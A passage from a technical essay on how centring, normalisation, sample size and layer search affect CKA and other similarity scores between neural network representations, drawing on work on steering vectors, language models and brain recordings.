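| Gemma-2 2B, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

The mean is short relative to the spread at Gemma-2's input and dominates only from about layer 8. Individual occurrences of a token vary around that token's average, so the spread of raw activations is larger than the table suggests. The mean is still large enough to dominate an uncentred comparison. Suppose two networks have a CKA of 0, each has a ratio of 0.66, and their activations vary only at right angles to their means. By the decomposition in the previous section, their uncentred alignment is at least about 0.84. At a ratio of 0.30, it is at least about 0.99.

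How a researcher extracts the activations also affects the size of the mean relative to the noise. Averaging over the n tokens of a text leaves μ intact but shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so longer texts look more alike regardless of content. Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention, is an extreme case. *Lost in State Space* (2026) fed it ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 when the same model's token outputs were averaged.

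### When subtracting the mean makes things worse

If the mean were only a nuisance, removing it should bring a model's similarities closer to what they are meant to track. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tested how well language models' representations of words predict people's similarity judgements. Centring improved accuracy in most cases, but only slightly.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested whether similarities between a language model's representations of 169 demographic groups, defined by combinations such as age and political party, matched survey data. The activations were strongly anisotropic, with a mean vector 0.95 times as long as the average activation. Across all pairs at layer 17, centring raised the correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301. But within each of the three types of combination tested, it lowered the correlation, from 0.455 to 0.375, from 0.490 to 0.454,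 and from 0.072 to 0.033. The researchers needed the comparisons within a type, so they decided not to centre. They had subtracted a single mean taken over all types, and subtracting each type's own mean might have worked better.

Centring keeps the distances between activations but changes the angles, so Klabunde and colleagues argue that translations can be ignored if angles don't matter. But the position of the origin matters inside a network. A ReLU unit switches on at a fixed threshold, attention computes dot products, and normalisation divides by a length measured from zero. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* cites further reasons not to treat anisotropy as just a defect. Some of the evidence against it depends on fragile measures, a perfectly even spread of directions can conflict with clustering, and explicitly regularising the geometry during training sometimes favours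 keeping or even increasing anisotropy.

### Can the next layer absorb the offset?

A standard argument for ignoring a constant offset in a layer's activations is that the next layer's bias can cancel it. Suppose the activations x feed into a linear layer that computes Wx + b. Adding a constant vector v to every activation changes the result to Wx + Wv + b. Replacing b with b − Wv cancels the extra term, so the network computes exactly what it did before. Raghu and colleagues made the same kind of argument for invertible linear maps. It suggests that the offset is an arbitrary result of how the network's computation is divided between activations and biases.

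The argument is reasonable for two separately trained networks. Each network's later weights developed together with its own activations, so they may already correct for any offset. But the layer needs a bias term to make this correction, and many recent language models leave biases out.

If the later weights are fixed, nothing cancels Wv. Suppose a ReLU unit in the next layer receives inputs of −1 and 1 for two prompts, so it outputs 0 and 1. An offset that lowers both inputs by 2 makes both outputs 0, so the unit no longer distinguishes the prompts. Linear CKA at the earlier layer is unaffected by the offset. The same problem arises whenever a researcher compares a network before and after a change that left the later layers' weights unchanged.

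Normalisation can defeat the argument even when the later weights are free to adjust. RMSNorm, which many language models apply before each attention or feed-forward step, rescales an activation vector with d units to a standard length:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / |x|,

followed by a learned multiplier for each unit. The length |x| includes the offset. Take two units, of which the first has activations 1, 2 and 4 on three inputs and the second is always 0. After RMSNorm the first unit is 1.41 on every input, because dividing by the length has removed the only difference between them. Now add a constant 3 to the second unit. The first unit becomes 0.45, 0.78 and 1.13, so the three inputs stay distinct. A later bias cannot reproduce this difference, since without the offset the normalised activations are identical. The same goes for LayerNorm, unless the offset is equal in every unit.

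A few units account for much of that length. Adler and colleagues identified units whose typical size was more than fifteen times the median for their layer: 10 of 768 in GPT-2, and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B. Earlier research had found that such units take nearly the same value whatever the token, so they contribute mostly to the mean. Adler and colleagues used averaged attention patterns in place of the real ones to predict how each token's average activation changes through the layers. When they also replaced each layer's pattern in Qwen-3-14B with a single average over all layers, the predictions had an average centred cosine of only 0.11 with the true values. Holding the large units at their normal values raised this to 0.62. Their explanation is that an error in one of these units changes the shared scale, which changes every other unit. With the correct patterns, holding the large units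 at their normal values made little difference (0.82 against 0.83), so these units caused problems only when the prediction was already wrong.

### Changing behaviour with a constant vector

Researchers can test more directly whether offsets matter by adding one. A steering vector is a constant vector that a researcher adds to a network's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour without changing its weights. The standard method, as described in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), is to collect two sets of responses that differ in some behaviour and subtract one set's mean activation from the other's. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding such a vector after a linear layer is equivalent to changing the layer's bias. This is the reverse of the absorption argument. If a bias can cancel an offset, then adding an offset without cancelling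 it amounts to changing the bias, which training also does.

Researchers can also train the vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four language models and used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train only one added vector per layer. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the GSM8K set of word problems from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for training all the weights. The grading required the answer in a particular box, so some of that gain probably comes from learning the format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 66.0% and reached 87.2% by either method. Across sixteen combinations of model, training set and test set, the added vectors scored between 6.9 points below and 7.9 points above full training.

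The same vector, added to every input, can help with different problems. A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), traced how this works in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at the last layer mostly made the word "To" more likely at the start of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the same gain. A vector one layer earlier did more, and worked largely through the final block's feed-forward layer, whose response depends on what else is in the activations. A constant vector's effect also varies between tokens in later layers, so a mean shift at one layer is generally not a mean shift at later ones. One layer after the addition, the shifts for different tokens still pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average shift. Deeper in the network, the cosine fell but stayed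 above 0.3.

The largest effects so far come from image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took six image models that others had improved with reinforcement learning, for example at rendering requested text or arranging several objects. They froze the original models and fitted constant vectors so that the models' predictions matched those of the improved versions. These vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement. They varied with the layer and the stage of generation but not with the prompt, so anything prompt-specific in the recovered improvement must come from the frozen network. In one of the base models, the researchers traced the effect to attention, through which the developing image draws on the prompt. When they made the image draw on the unsteered version of the prompt instead, most of the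 gain in text rendering disappeared.

The simplest constant, the average difference between the improved model's activations and the original's, recovered far less, from 12% to 79% of the gain depending on the model. For text rendering, the part of the fitted vector perpendicular to this average difference kept 96% of the fitted vector's gain. So a constant vector can change behaviour a great deal, but the mean shift from training need not be the constant that affects behaviour most.

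Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally produce something close to a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a weight matrix. For each model, the researchers recorded what the addition contributed on 20 tokens of training text and 20 tokens about the battle of Trafalgar. In nearly every task, the 40 contributions lay almost exactly along one line. Their size and sign could still vary from token to token, and centring removes only their average, not this variation.

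All these experiments add a vector to a network whose other weights stay fixed, and the effect depends on those weights. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain that version got from its own vectors, but vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned 7B model worse than it was with no added vector. Offsets can therefore matter within one network but still be a poor basis for comparing two unrelated networks, because their later weights differ.

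## Does centring change which models look alike?

Centring can raise or lower the similarity scores of all pairs of models. It can also change the order of the scores, so that a model has a different closest match. Only a change in order affects which models look most alike, but most of the published evidence is about scores rising or falling overall.

The four-input example showed that the order can change. To see when to expect this, take the earlier formula for networks whose activations vary at right angles to their means:

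A = (1 + rs · CKA) / √((1 + r²)(1 + s²)).

Here r and s are the size of each network's centred Gram matrix relative to the contribution of its mean. If every model in a comparison has the same ratio r, the formula reduces to (1 + r² · CKA) / (1 + r²), which increases linearly with CKA, so centring changes the scores but not their order. With r = 0.3, for example, pairs with a CKA of 0.3 and 0.9 have uncentred alignments of 0.942 and 0.992.

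Centring can change the order of similarity when the models' ratios differ. Suppose models X and Y both have a ratio of 0.3 and a CKA of 0.3 with each other, while model Z has a ratio of 1 and a CKA of 0.9 with X. The uncentred alignment is 0.942 for X and Y but 0.860 for X and Z, so X appears closer to Y even though its CKA with Z is higher. Real models probably differ this much. The ratio is at most the representations' mean squared distance from their mean, divided by the squared length of that mean. From Adler and colleagues' measurements, this limit is roughly 0.09 in the last layer of GPT-2, 0.44 in the last layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9 at Gemma's input.

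A direct test would compute CKA with and without the centring matrix on the same activations from many language models, then compare the two rankings. No published study appears to have done this. The available experiments either change something else along with centring or centre something other than activations.

### Thirty representations before and after centring

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared 30 representations from 24 models. The models were six language models, six text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector), six image models, and six multimodal models with separate encoders for text and images. The largest had about 4 billion parameters. The inputs were captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. The image encoders processed the photographs, and the text models processed the captions. Each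 language model's representation of a caption was its middle layer's activations, averaged over the caption's tokens.

Their main score was neighbour overlap. For each item, they listed the ten closest items in each representation and calculated what share of the two lists matched. They averaged the score over ten random samples of 1,000 items. In a sample of that size, unrelated representations would share about 1% of their neighbours. They calculated the score once with activation vectors scaled to length 1, and once after subtracting the mean and scaling to length 1 again.

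This treatment increased overlap for all 435 pairs of representations. The researchers repeated the comparison with seven other scores, including CKA, debiased CKA and overlap among 100 neighbours, and found higher alignment for "nearly all pairs of models and metrics". The trend also held on two other datasets of captioned images.

This is strong evidence that centring raises the scores, but it doesn't settle whether centring changes their order. Two pairs can both rise and still swap places, for example if one goes from 0.30 to 0.35 and the other from 0.28 to 0.40. The paper discusses the rise but not the ranking of pairs. Some broad patterns would be hard to overturn, since overlap was already extremely high among the language models and among the text encoders before centring. Closer comparisons, such as which of two language models a third one resembles more, might or might not change.

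Bangachev and colleagues interpret the rise using a statistical model in which a representation combines a signal shared by all models, a bias specific to each model, and noise. On this view, the mean activation is part of the bias, and removing it brings the models closer to the shared signal. They add that the bias need not equal the mean, so subtracting the mean may leave other biases in place. But a higher score doesn't show that the treated vectors are better representations. Cortes and colleagues could check their alignment scores against prediction accuracy, but this experiment has no such check.

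The researchers also tried using a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained for the purpose) to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This usually raised overlap among ten neighbours but consistently lowered it among 100. So not every treatment raises every score, though centring and re-normalising raised nearly all of them.

The sparse features are also the paper's clearest hint that preparation can change which models look alike. Two image models, both versions of ViT-MAE, had surprisingly low overlap with the others with ordinary activations, but most of this gap disappeared with sparse features. Centring may have contributed, because the autoencoder subtracts an offset that starts at the mean activation and then changes during training. However, the autoencoder also discards all but a few features per input, so the experiment can't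 separate the two effects.

### Normalising before or after centring

CKA already subtracts the mean, so centring the activations beforehand does not change it. The rise in CKA in Bangachev and colleagues' experiment must therefore have come from scaling the vectors to length 1 a second time, after centring.

The same holds for neighbour overlap. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the nearest neighbours by angle are also the nearest by distance. Subtracting the mean shifts every vector by the same amount, which leaves these distances unchanged. The lists of neighbours can change only when the vectors are then rescaled to length 1.

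The order of centring and normalising affects the result. Normalising gives every vector length 1, but the mean of these vectors is usually not zero. Subtracting that mean leaves vectors of unequal length. Normalising again makes the lengths equal, but usually makes the mean nonzero again.

For example, suppose two models represent four inputs with vectors that already have length 1:

| Input | Model P | Model Q |
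|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.28, 0.96) |
| 2 | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 3 | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| 4 | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.28, 0.96) |

Both models have the mean (0, 0.88). Subtracting it turns P's first vector into (0.60, −0.08), with length 0.61, and its second into (0.28, 0.08), with length 0.29. Scaling both to length 1 gives (0.99, −0.13) and (0.96, 0.27), which are now much closer together. The scores for P and Q change as follows:

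| Preparation | Uncentred alignment | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | 0.940 | 0.588 |
| Length 1, then centred | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| Length 1, centred, then length 1 again | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Centring alone lowers uncentred alignment and has no effect on CKA. Normalising again raises both scores to almost 1. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows might conclude that centring had revealed a close resemblance between P and Q, when the second normalisation produced it.

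Each input is on the same side of the mean in P and Q, but its distance from the mean differs. Inputs 1 and 4 are the farthest from the mean in P, while inputs 2 and 3 are the farthest in Q. The second normalisation removes nearly all of this difference by placing every input at the same distance from the mean. The resulting higher score is more useful if the distances mostly reflect something incidental, such as the length of the caption. But if they reflect how strongly a model responds to an input, the score has risen because the normalisation discarded a real difference.

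The second normalisation matters for CKA because CKA gives much more weight to inputs far from the mean. An input's dot product with itself grows with the square of its distance from the mean, and CKA's denominator squares that product again. An input twice as far from the mean as another therefore contributes sixteen times as much through its diagonal entry. Re-normalising gives all inputs about equal weight. One would expect the gains that Bangachev and colleagues found if each input's direction from the mean were more similar across their models than its distance.

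The first normalisation doesn't have the same effect when the mean is long, because the vectors then occupy a small patch of the sphere around the origin, and scaling them to length 1 barely changes how far each one lies from the centre of the patch. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), which compares sensory representations with motor behaviour, builds its Gram matrix from cosine similarities and then centres it, following Huh and colleagues. This order corresponds to the first two rows of the table, where CKA is 0.588. Centring before normalising would give 0.999 on the same activations.

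### Code models and sequence length

The most striking reversal on real networks comes from comparing programming languages within one model rather than comparing different models. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* examined a claim that language models trained on code represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Earlier work had supported this claim by averaging each program's activations over its tokens and taking the cosine between the averages for two languages.

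The study used four code models and 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem it computed "Python proximity", which is how much more similar another language's solution is to the Python solution than to the solutions in the remaining languages. It then tested how well the ratio between the token counts of the shortest and longest solutions predicted this proximity. This ratio alone explained between 52% and 75% of the variance, depending on the model. The depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens they had in common added almost nothing.

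Text length matters because averages over longer texts lie closer to the mean activation. The study demonstrated this with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, using a mean vector of length 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. By its formula, two unrelated texts of 100 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.71, which rises to 0.79 if one text is lengthened to 333 tokens, even though neither text has any content.

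The study compared three scores on the same problems in one of the models, CodeLlama-7B. The length coefficient is how many standard deviations Python proximity changes when the length ratio rises by one standard deviation.

| Score | Variance explained by length, syntax depth and shared tokens | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of averaged activations | 72% | +0.86 |
| RV coefficient | 30% | +0.51 |
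| Linear CKA | 13% | −0.37 |

Switching from cosine to CKA cuts the explained variance by 83% and turns the length coefficient negative. It also makes Python appear further from the other languages than they are from one another, whereas it appears closer under cosine. The reversal is for this one model. For plain similarity between languages, length explained 60% to 79% of the variance in cosine across all four models, and at most 5% in CKA.

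However, we can't attribute this change to centring, because the two comparisons differ in other ways, any of which could change the result. Cosine compares two averaged vectors, while CKA compares two tables with one row per token. To match the rows, the study also kept only tokens that appeared in both programs.

The study's CKA may not have been centred. The paper gives the short formula for linear CKA, which is correct only if the activations' means have already been subtracted, but it doesn't mention subtracting them. It also describes linear CKA as not invariant to translation, which is true only of the uncentred score. The RV coefficient should equal linear CKA, but the two have opposite signs in the table, so they must have been calculated differently.

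Some of the scores are also suspiciously high. The average CKA was 0.9997 between English and French sentences in Mistral-7B, a general language model, and 0.997 between Python and the other programming languages in CodeLlama-13B. Uncentred alignment gives values this high when both means are long, but another possible explanation is the small number of matched tokens, which could be as low as three for English and French.

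A cleaner test would keep the same pooling and tokens, subtract the mean from the averaged activations, and recompute the cosine. In the study's random-vector model, this would bring the expected cosine between unrelated texts to zero at every length. The test would show how much of the length effect comes from the mean.

The benefit would vary between models. According to the study's formula, length matters most when the noise left after averaging is about as large as the mean. Cosines are all near 1 when the mean is much larger than the noise, and near 0 when it is much smaller. In Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variance in cosine for English and French, and 33% for English and German. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, it explained less than 1% when the researchers averaged over tokens. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which spreads its representations more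 evenly around the origin.

### Centring what agents would do

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of centring, although it doesn't use activations. It studies AI agents, treating each as a language model combined with the software that manages its history and planning. It gives every agent the same recorded sequences of actions and computes the log probability the agent would have assigned to each action. It then subtracts the agent's average from each value.

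The list resembles an activation matrix with a single column, so the arithmetic is the same as in CKA. What it removes is different: an agent's average log-probability reflects its overall confidence in the recorded actions. For example, suppose three agents assign these log-probabilities to four actions:

| Action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | −5 | −2 |
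| 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | −3 | −5 | −2 |

Without centring, the average squared difference is 4 between agents 1 and 2 and 1 between agents 1 and 3, so agent 3 looks closer to agent 1. With centring, the differences are 0 and 1, so agent 2 looks closer. The same actions are relatively likely under agents 1 and 2, but agent 2 is less confident throughout. In general, the uncentred average squared difference equals the centred one plus the square of the difference between the two agents' averages.

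Fujikawa and colleagues also measured how differently the agents behaved, so they could check whether the centred or uncentred distance was better. They ran eight models on 988 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and had every model score every other model's actions. They used these scores to calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, for each of the 28 pairs. Their theory gave a tighter error bound for the uncentred distance, but only for almost identical agents. In the experiment, centring improved the correlation with the measured divergence and reduced the error.

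In this experiment, the better of the two centred estimates, which treats each step separately, put the pairs in almost the right order (its rank correlation with the measured divergence was 0.95), but it was too high by a median factor of 7.5. An estimate that first summed the log-probabilities over each sequence of actions had a rank correlation of 0.94 and was too high by a factor of 74. The researchers therefore used the distances only to rank pairs.

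A larger experiment with 100 models tested whether the discarded average was informative. On its own, the average predicted the models' success rates in ALFWorld with a correlation of only 0.20, compared with 0.63 for the number of parameters and 0.88 for predictions based on a model's nearest neighbours in the centred data. The average did somewhat better in two of three other environments, but its correlation never exceeded 0.33.

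This is good evidence for centring log-probabilities when comparing behaviour, but it doesn't transfer directly to activations. One agent may assign lower probabilities than another to all the recorded actions and still choose the same actions. But shifting a network's mean activation can change its behaviour if the later layers stay the same, as the steering experiments showed.

### An arbitrary choice that centring leaves in place

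The order of the scores sometimes depends on something that centring can't remove. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies networks whose inputs have a symmetry, such as directions around a circle. In its simplest case, four ReLU units have preferred directions 90 degrees apart, and each responds to inputs less than 90 degrees from its own. If all four preferred directions turn by the same angle φ and the output weights are adjusted to match, the network can still reproduce its input perfectly, so the task doesn't determine φ.

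The Gram matrix depends on φ. For test inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, its diagonal entries are 1, the entries for opposite inputs are 0, and the entries for inputs 90 degrees apart are sin φ cos φ. At φ = 0, the entries for inputs 90 degrees apart are 0 because each input activates only one unit. At φ = 45 degrees, they are 0.5 because each input activates two units and shares one with each neighbouring input. Changing φ does not simply rotate the activations, so CKA's invariances don't cover it.

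For the networks at 0 and 45 degrees, the score is 0.816 with or without centring. This match is a coincidence. For the networks at 0 and 15 degrees, uncentred alignment is 0.943 and CKA is 0.962. In both pairs, the networks do the same job equally well but score below 1 because of an arbitrary angle.

The effect fades as the number of units grows, if each unit still responds to half the circle. With n units, where n is a multiple of four, the similarity of two inputs can vary over a range of (2/n) tan(π/n). This range is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. But a network with many units may use only a few distinct ones. In simulations with 15 hidden units, noisy training gradually aligned the units' weights in four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

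Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. They estimated each network's arbitrary angle from its units' responses. Among networks with 15 active units, the angle had almost no relation to how accurately a network reproduced the images (a correlation of 0.03). But the CKA between two networks fell steeply as their angles moved apart (a correlation of −0.91). A ranking of these networks by CKA would therefore mostly reflect their angles, which make almost no difference to how well they do the task.

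They found that the similarity matrices of three standard image models (ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2) also changed with the starting angle of a set of rotated images. They claim only that the effect can occur in such models. Object recognition may depend on which way up an image is, and if it does, a difference in angle would be a real difference between representations.

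## What else can distort a centred score?

The arbitrary angle in the last example is a property of the networks. Other distortions come from how researchers collect activations and compute the score, and centring doesn't remove them. Their most common cause is using too few inputs.

### Unrelated networks with a score of 0.95

Suppose two networks have d units each, and every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The networks have nothing in common, so a good score should be close to 0.

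In each network's Gram matrix, the diagonal entries are the inputs' dot products with themselves. Each is a sum of d squares that average 1, so it is about d. The off-diagonal entries are the dot products of different inputs. Each is a sum of d products that average 0, and its square averages d. Centring barely changes these values, because the means are already close to 0.

In the numerator of CKA, the products of off-diagonal entries cancel on average. The diagonal products can't cancel because they are all positive, and they add up to about nd². In the denominator, each squared norm contains n diagonal entries that contribute d² each and about n² off-diagonal entries that contribute d each. Therefore

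CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With 200 prompts and 4,096 units, a common width for language models, two unrelated networks score 0.95. The score falls slowly as the number of inputs grows:

| Inputs | CKA of unrelated networks with 4,096 units |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Limited Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for networks with different widths d₁ and d₂ as 1/√((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)). With the same inputs, a wider network gets a higher score just because it is wider.

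Networks that do share something also get inflated scores. If their CKA would be c with unlimited inputs, this random model gives a score of about (d + cn)/(d + n) with n inputs and d units. For 200 inputs and 4,096 units, a true CKA of 0.25 becomes 0.965, compared with 0.953 for unrelated networks. The full range from 0 to 1 shrinks to the top twentieth of the scale, much as long means compress the range of an uncentred score. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for networks with a partly shared signal and a fixed number of inputs, the score approaches 1 as the width grows.

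Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so their baseline is usually lower. The relevant number is the effective dimension,

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals d if all d directions have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it. Putting γ in place of d gives a rough baseline for real activations. With 200 inputs and an effective dimension of 20, the baseline is 20/220, or 0.09.

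The effective dimension differs a lot between models, so we can't correct for small samples by subtracting the same amount from every score. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured a related quantity, the share of principal components needed to explain a given percentage of the variance. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components explained 95% of the variance. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the share fell gradually from layer to layer.

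### Leaving out the diagonal

Debiased CKA removes this inflation by leaving out the diagonal. Setting the diagonal of a centred Gram matrix to zero is not enough, because ordinary centring has already mixed each diagonal entry into the row and column means. The estimator instead sets the diagonal of the original Gram matrix K to zero and then centres it with different divisors. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the formula, which comes from Székely and Rizzo. If Rᵢ is the sum of row i after zeroing the diagonal, and T is the sum of all entries, then for i ≠ j

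K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − Rᵢ/(n − 2) − Rⱼ/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

and K̃ᵢᵢ = 0. The unbiased estimate of HSIC is

HSIC_u(K, L) = ⟨K̃, L̃⟩ / (n(n − 3)),

which requires at least four inputs. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in both the numerator and the denominator. The rows of K̃ still sum to zero, and a mean shift still has no effect on the score.

Debiased CKA can be negative. For models A and B in the earlier four-input example, it is −0.5, whereas ordinary CKA is 0. Two independent features measured on four inputs will usually have some covariance by chance, so when the covariance is exactly zero, the debiased estimate falls below zero. The score is also very noisy with so few inputs, and removing the bias doesn't reduce the noise.

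The HSIC estimate is strictly unbiased, but Chun and colleagues point out that dividing one estimate by the square root of the product of two others introduces some bias again. They found this effect much smaller than the others they studied. Averaging the HSIC estimates over several independent samples before taking the ratio reduces it further.

Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on brain recordings, for which data are scarce. They used each version to measure how similar the recordings were to the layers of two image-recognition networks. The people recorded looked at photographs, 720 for functional MRI and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that the response to one image was paired with the network's activations for another.

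Shuffling did not change ordinary CKA for MEG and lowered it only slightly for functional MRI. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for functional MRI but still zero for MEG. The high ordinary CKA scores for MEG were therefore not evidence that the networks responded to the images as the brain did. Only debiased CKA reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

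Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds to a general structure in brain data as well as to the images. I think most of this effect comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, because a shuffled response still has a large dot product with itself. That would also explain their finding that ordinary CKA rises as data become more like random noise, which has a higher effective dimension.

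 The two explanations are compatible, because the structure of the data determines its effective dimension.

Brain research also has the problem of too few units, because electrodes reach only a small share of the neurons in a region. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low. If a researcher records q₁ and q₂ units from two populations with effective dimensions γ₁ and γ₂, the expected score is roughly the true CKA divided by

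√((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)).

With 200 recorded units and an effective dimension of 300 on each side, two perfectly aligned populations score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared separate sets of electrodes in the same visual area of the same monkey. The true value should be 1 on average, but ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below that and varied with the number of electrodes. An estimator that also corrects for missing units came close to 1.

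This correction is rarely necessary for language models, since researchers can record every unit in a layer. It matters if they keep only a random subset of units to save memory, or treat the units as a sample from a larger population.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of 1,024 scores will be well above the average, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Debiasing doesn't solve this problem, because the scores of unrelated layers still vary around zero and researchers still report the highest.

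Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and the search by repeating the entire analysis on shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with the inputs correctly matched, and record the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order in all its layers. Recompute every pair and record the highest score again.
3. Repeat the second step K times with different random orders. They recommend at least 200.
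4. Sort the real result and the K shuffled results together. The threshold τ is the value 95% of the way up the list, which for K = 200 is the 191st of 201.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

They also report a p-value, calculated by adding one to the number of shuffled results at least as high as s, then dividing the total by K + 1. The procedure for a single pair of layers chosen in advance is the same, but without the search.

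The random networks above show why the last step works. With 200 inputs and 4,096 units, networks with a true CKA of 0.25 scored 0.965, and unrelated networks scored 0.953. Setting τ to 0.953 gives (0.965 − 0.953)/(1 − 0.953), which is 0.25 with unrounded scores. In practice, τ is slightly above the average shuffled score, so the calibrated score is slightly lower.

Using the same shuffled order in every layer preserves the relations between a model's layers. In simulations with unrelated models, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still gave inflated scores. Shuffling doesn't change the mean activation, so one can centre the activations once and rearrange the Gram matrix for each shuffle. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

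The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so they break this assumption. When inputs are grouped like this, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping, for example by moving whole texts.

### What remains of the convergence between models

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, using 1,024 images with matching texts and 204 pairs of one image model and one language model. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration:

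| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased linear CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap among 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Correcting each score for small samples removed only part of the trend, since debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration. Calibration, which also accounts for the search over layers, removed the rest. For ordinary linear CKA, calibration made the trend much weaker but left a correlation of 0.45.

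All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance would explain (p < 0.05). The models share some overall geometry, but there is little evidence that they share more of it as they become more capable. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are several years old, so the result may not hold for current models.

Neighbour overlap barely changed because its baseline is low and doesn't depend on width. On average, two unrelated models share k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, which is again about 1% here. The upward trend was clearest for small neighbourhoods and flattened for larger ones.

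The models placed the same items near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues tested this using Gaussian CKA with a very small bandwidth, which depends on exact distances between close neighbours. The raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were about 0. At such a small bandwidth, each input is similar only to itself, so both Gram matrices are nearly diagonal and match regardless of what the models have learned.

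In an informal test of six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the highest debiased CKA between models from different families was only about 0.2 across 10,000 texts. Two Llama models of different sizes reached 0.91, but at the input layer, before either had processed the text. They split text into tokens in the same way, which probably explains much of that score.

### A few extreme units or tokens

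CKA gives the most weight to directions with the most variance, so a few units can determine the score. Centring removes most of the influence of units with very large but nearly constant values, but it doesn't help with units whose values are extreme on only some tokens.

For example, suppose two networks process ten texts of 100 tokens each. In each network, the activations vary equally in 50 directions, with a total variance of 1, and this variation is unrelated between the networks. Each network also has one extra unit, whose activation is 10 on the first token of every text and 0 on all other tokens.

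The extra unit's mean is only 0.1, so centring barely changes it. Its variance is 0.99, compared with 0.02 for each of the other directions. CKA squares these variances, which gives 0.98 for the extra unit and 50 × 0.0004 = 0.02 for the other 50 directions combined. Ignoring the small-sample bias, the networks have a CKA of 0.98, although they share only the information about which token comes first. Debiasing makes no difference, because the ten first tokens also have large dot products with one another, and these are off the diagonal.

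Extreme values can also hide a similarity. If the extra units responded to different tokens in the two networks, CKA would be about 0.02 even if the other 50 directions matched perfectly.

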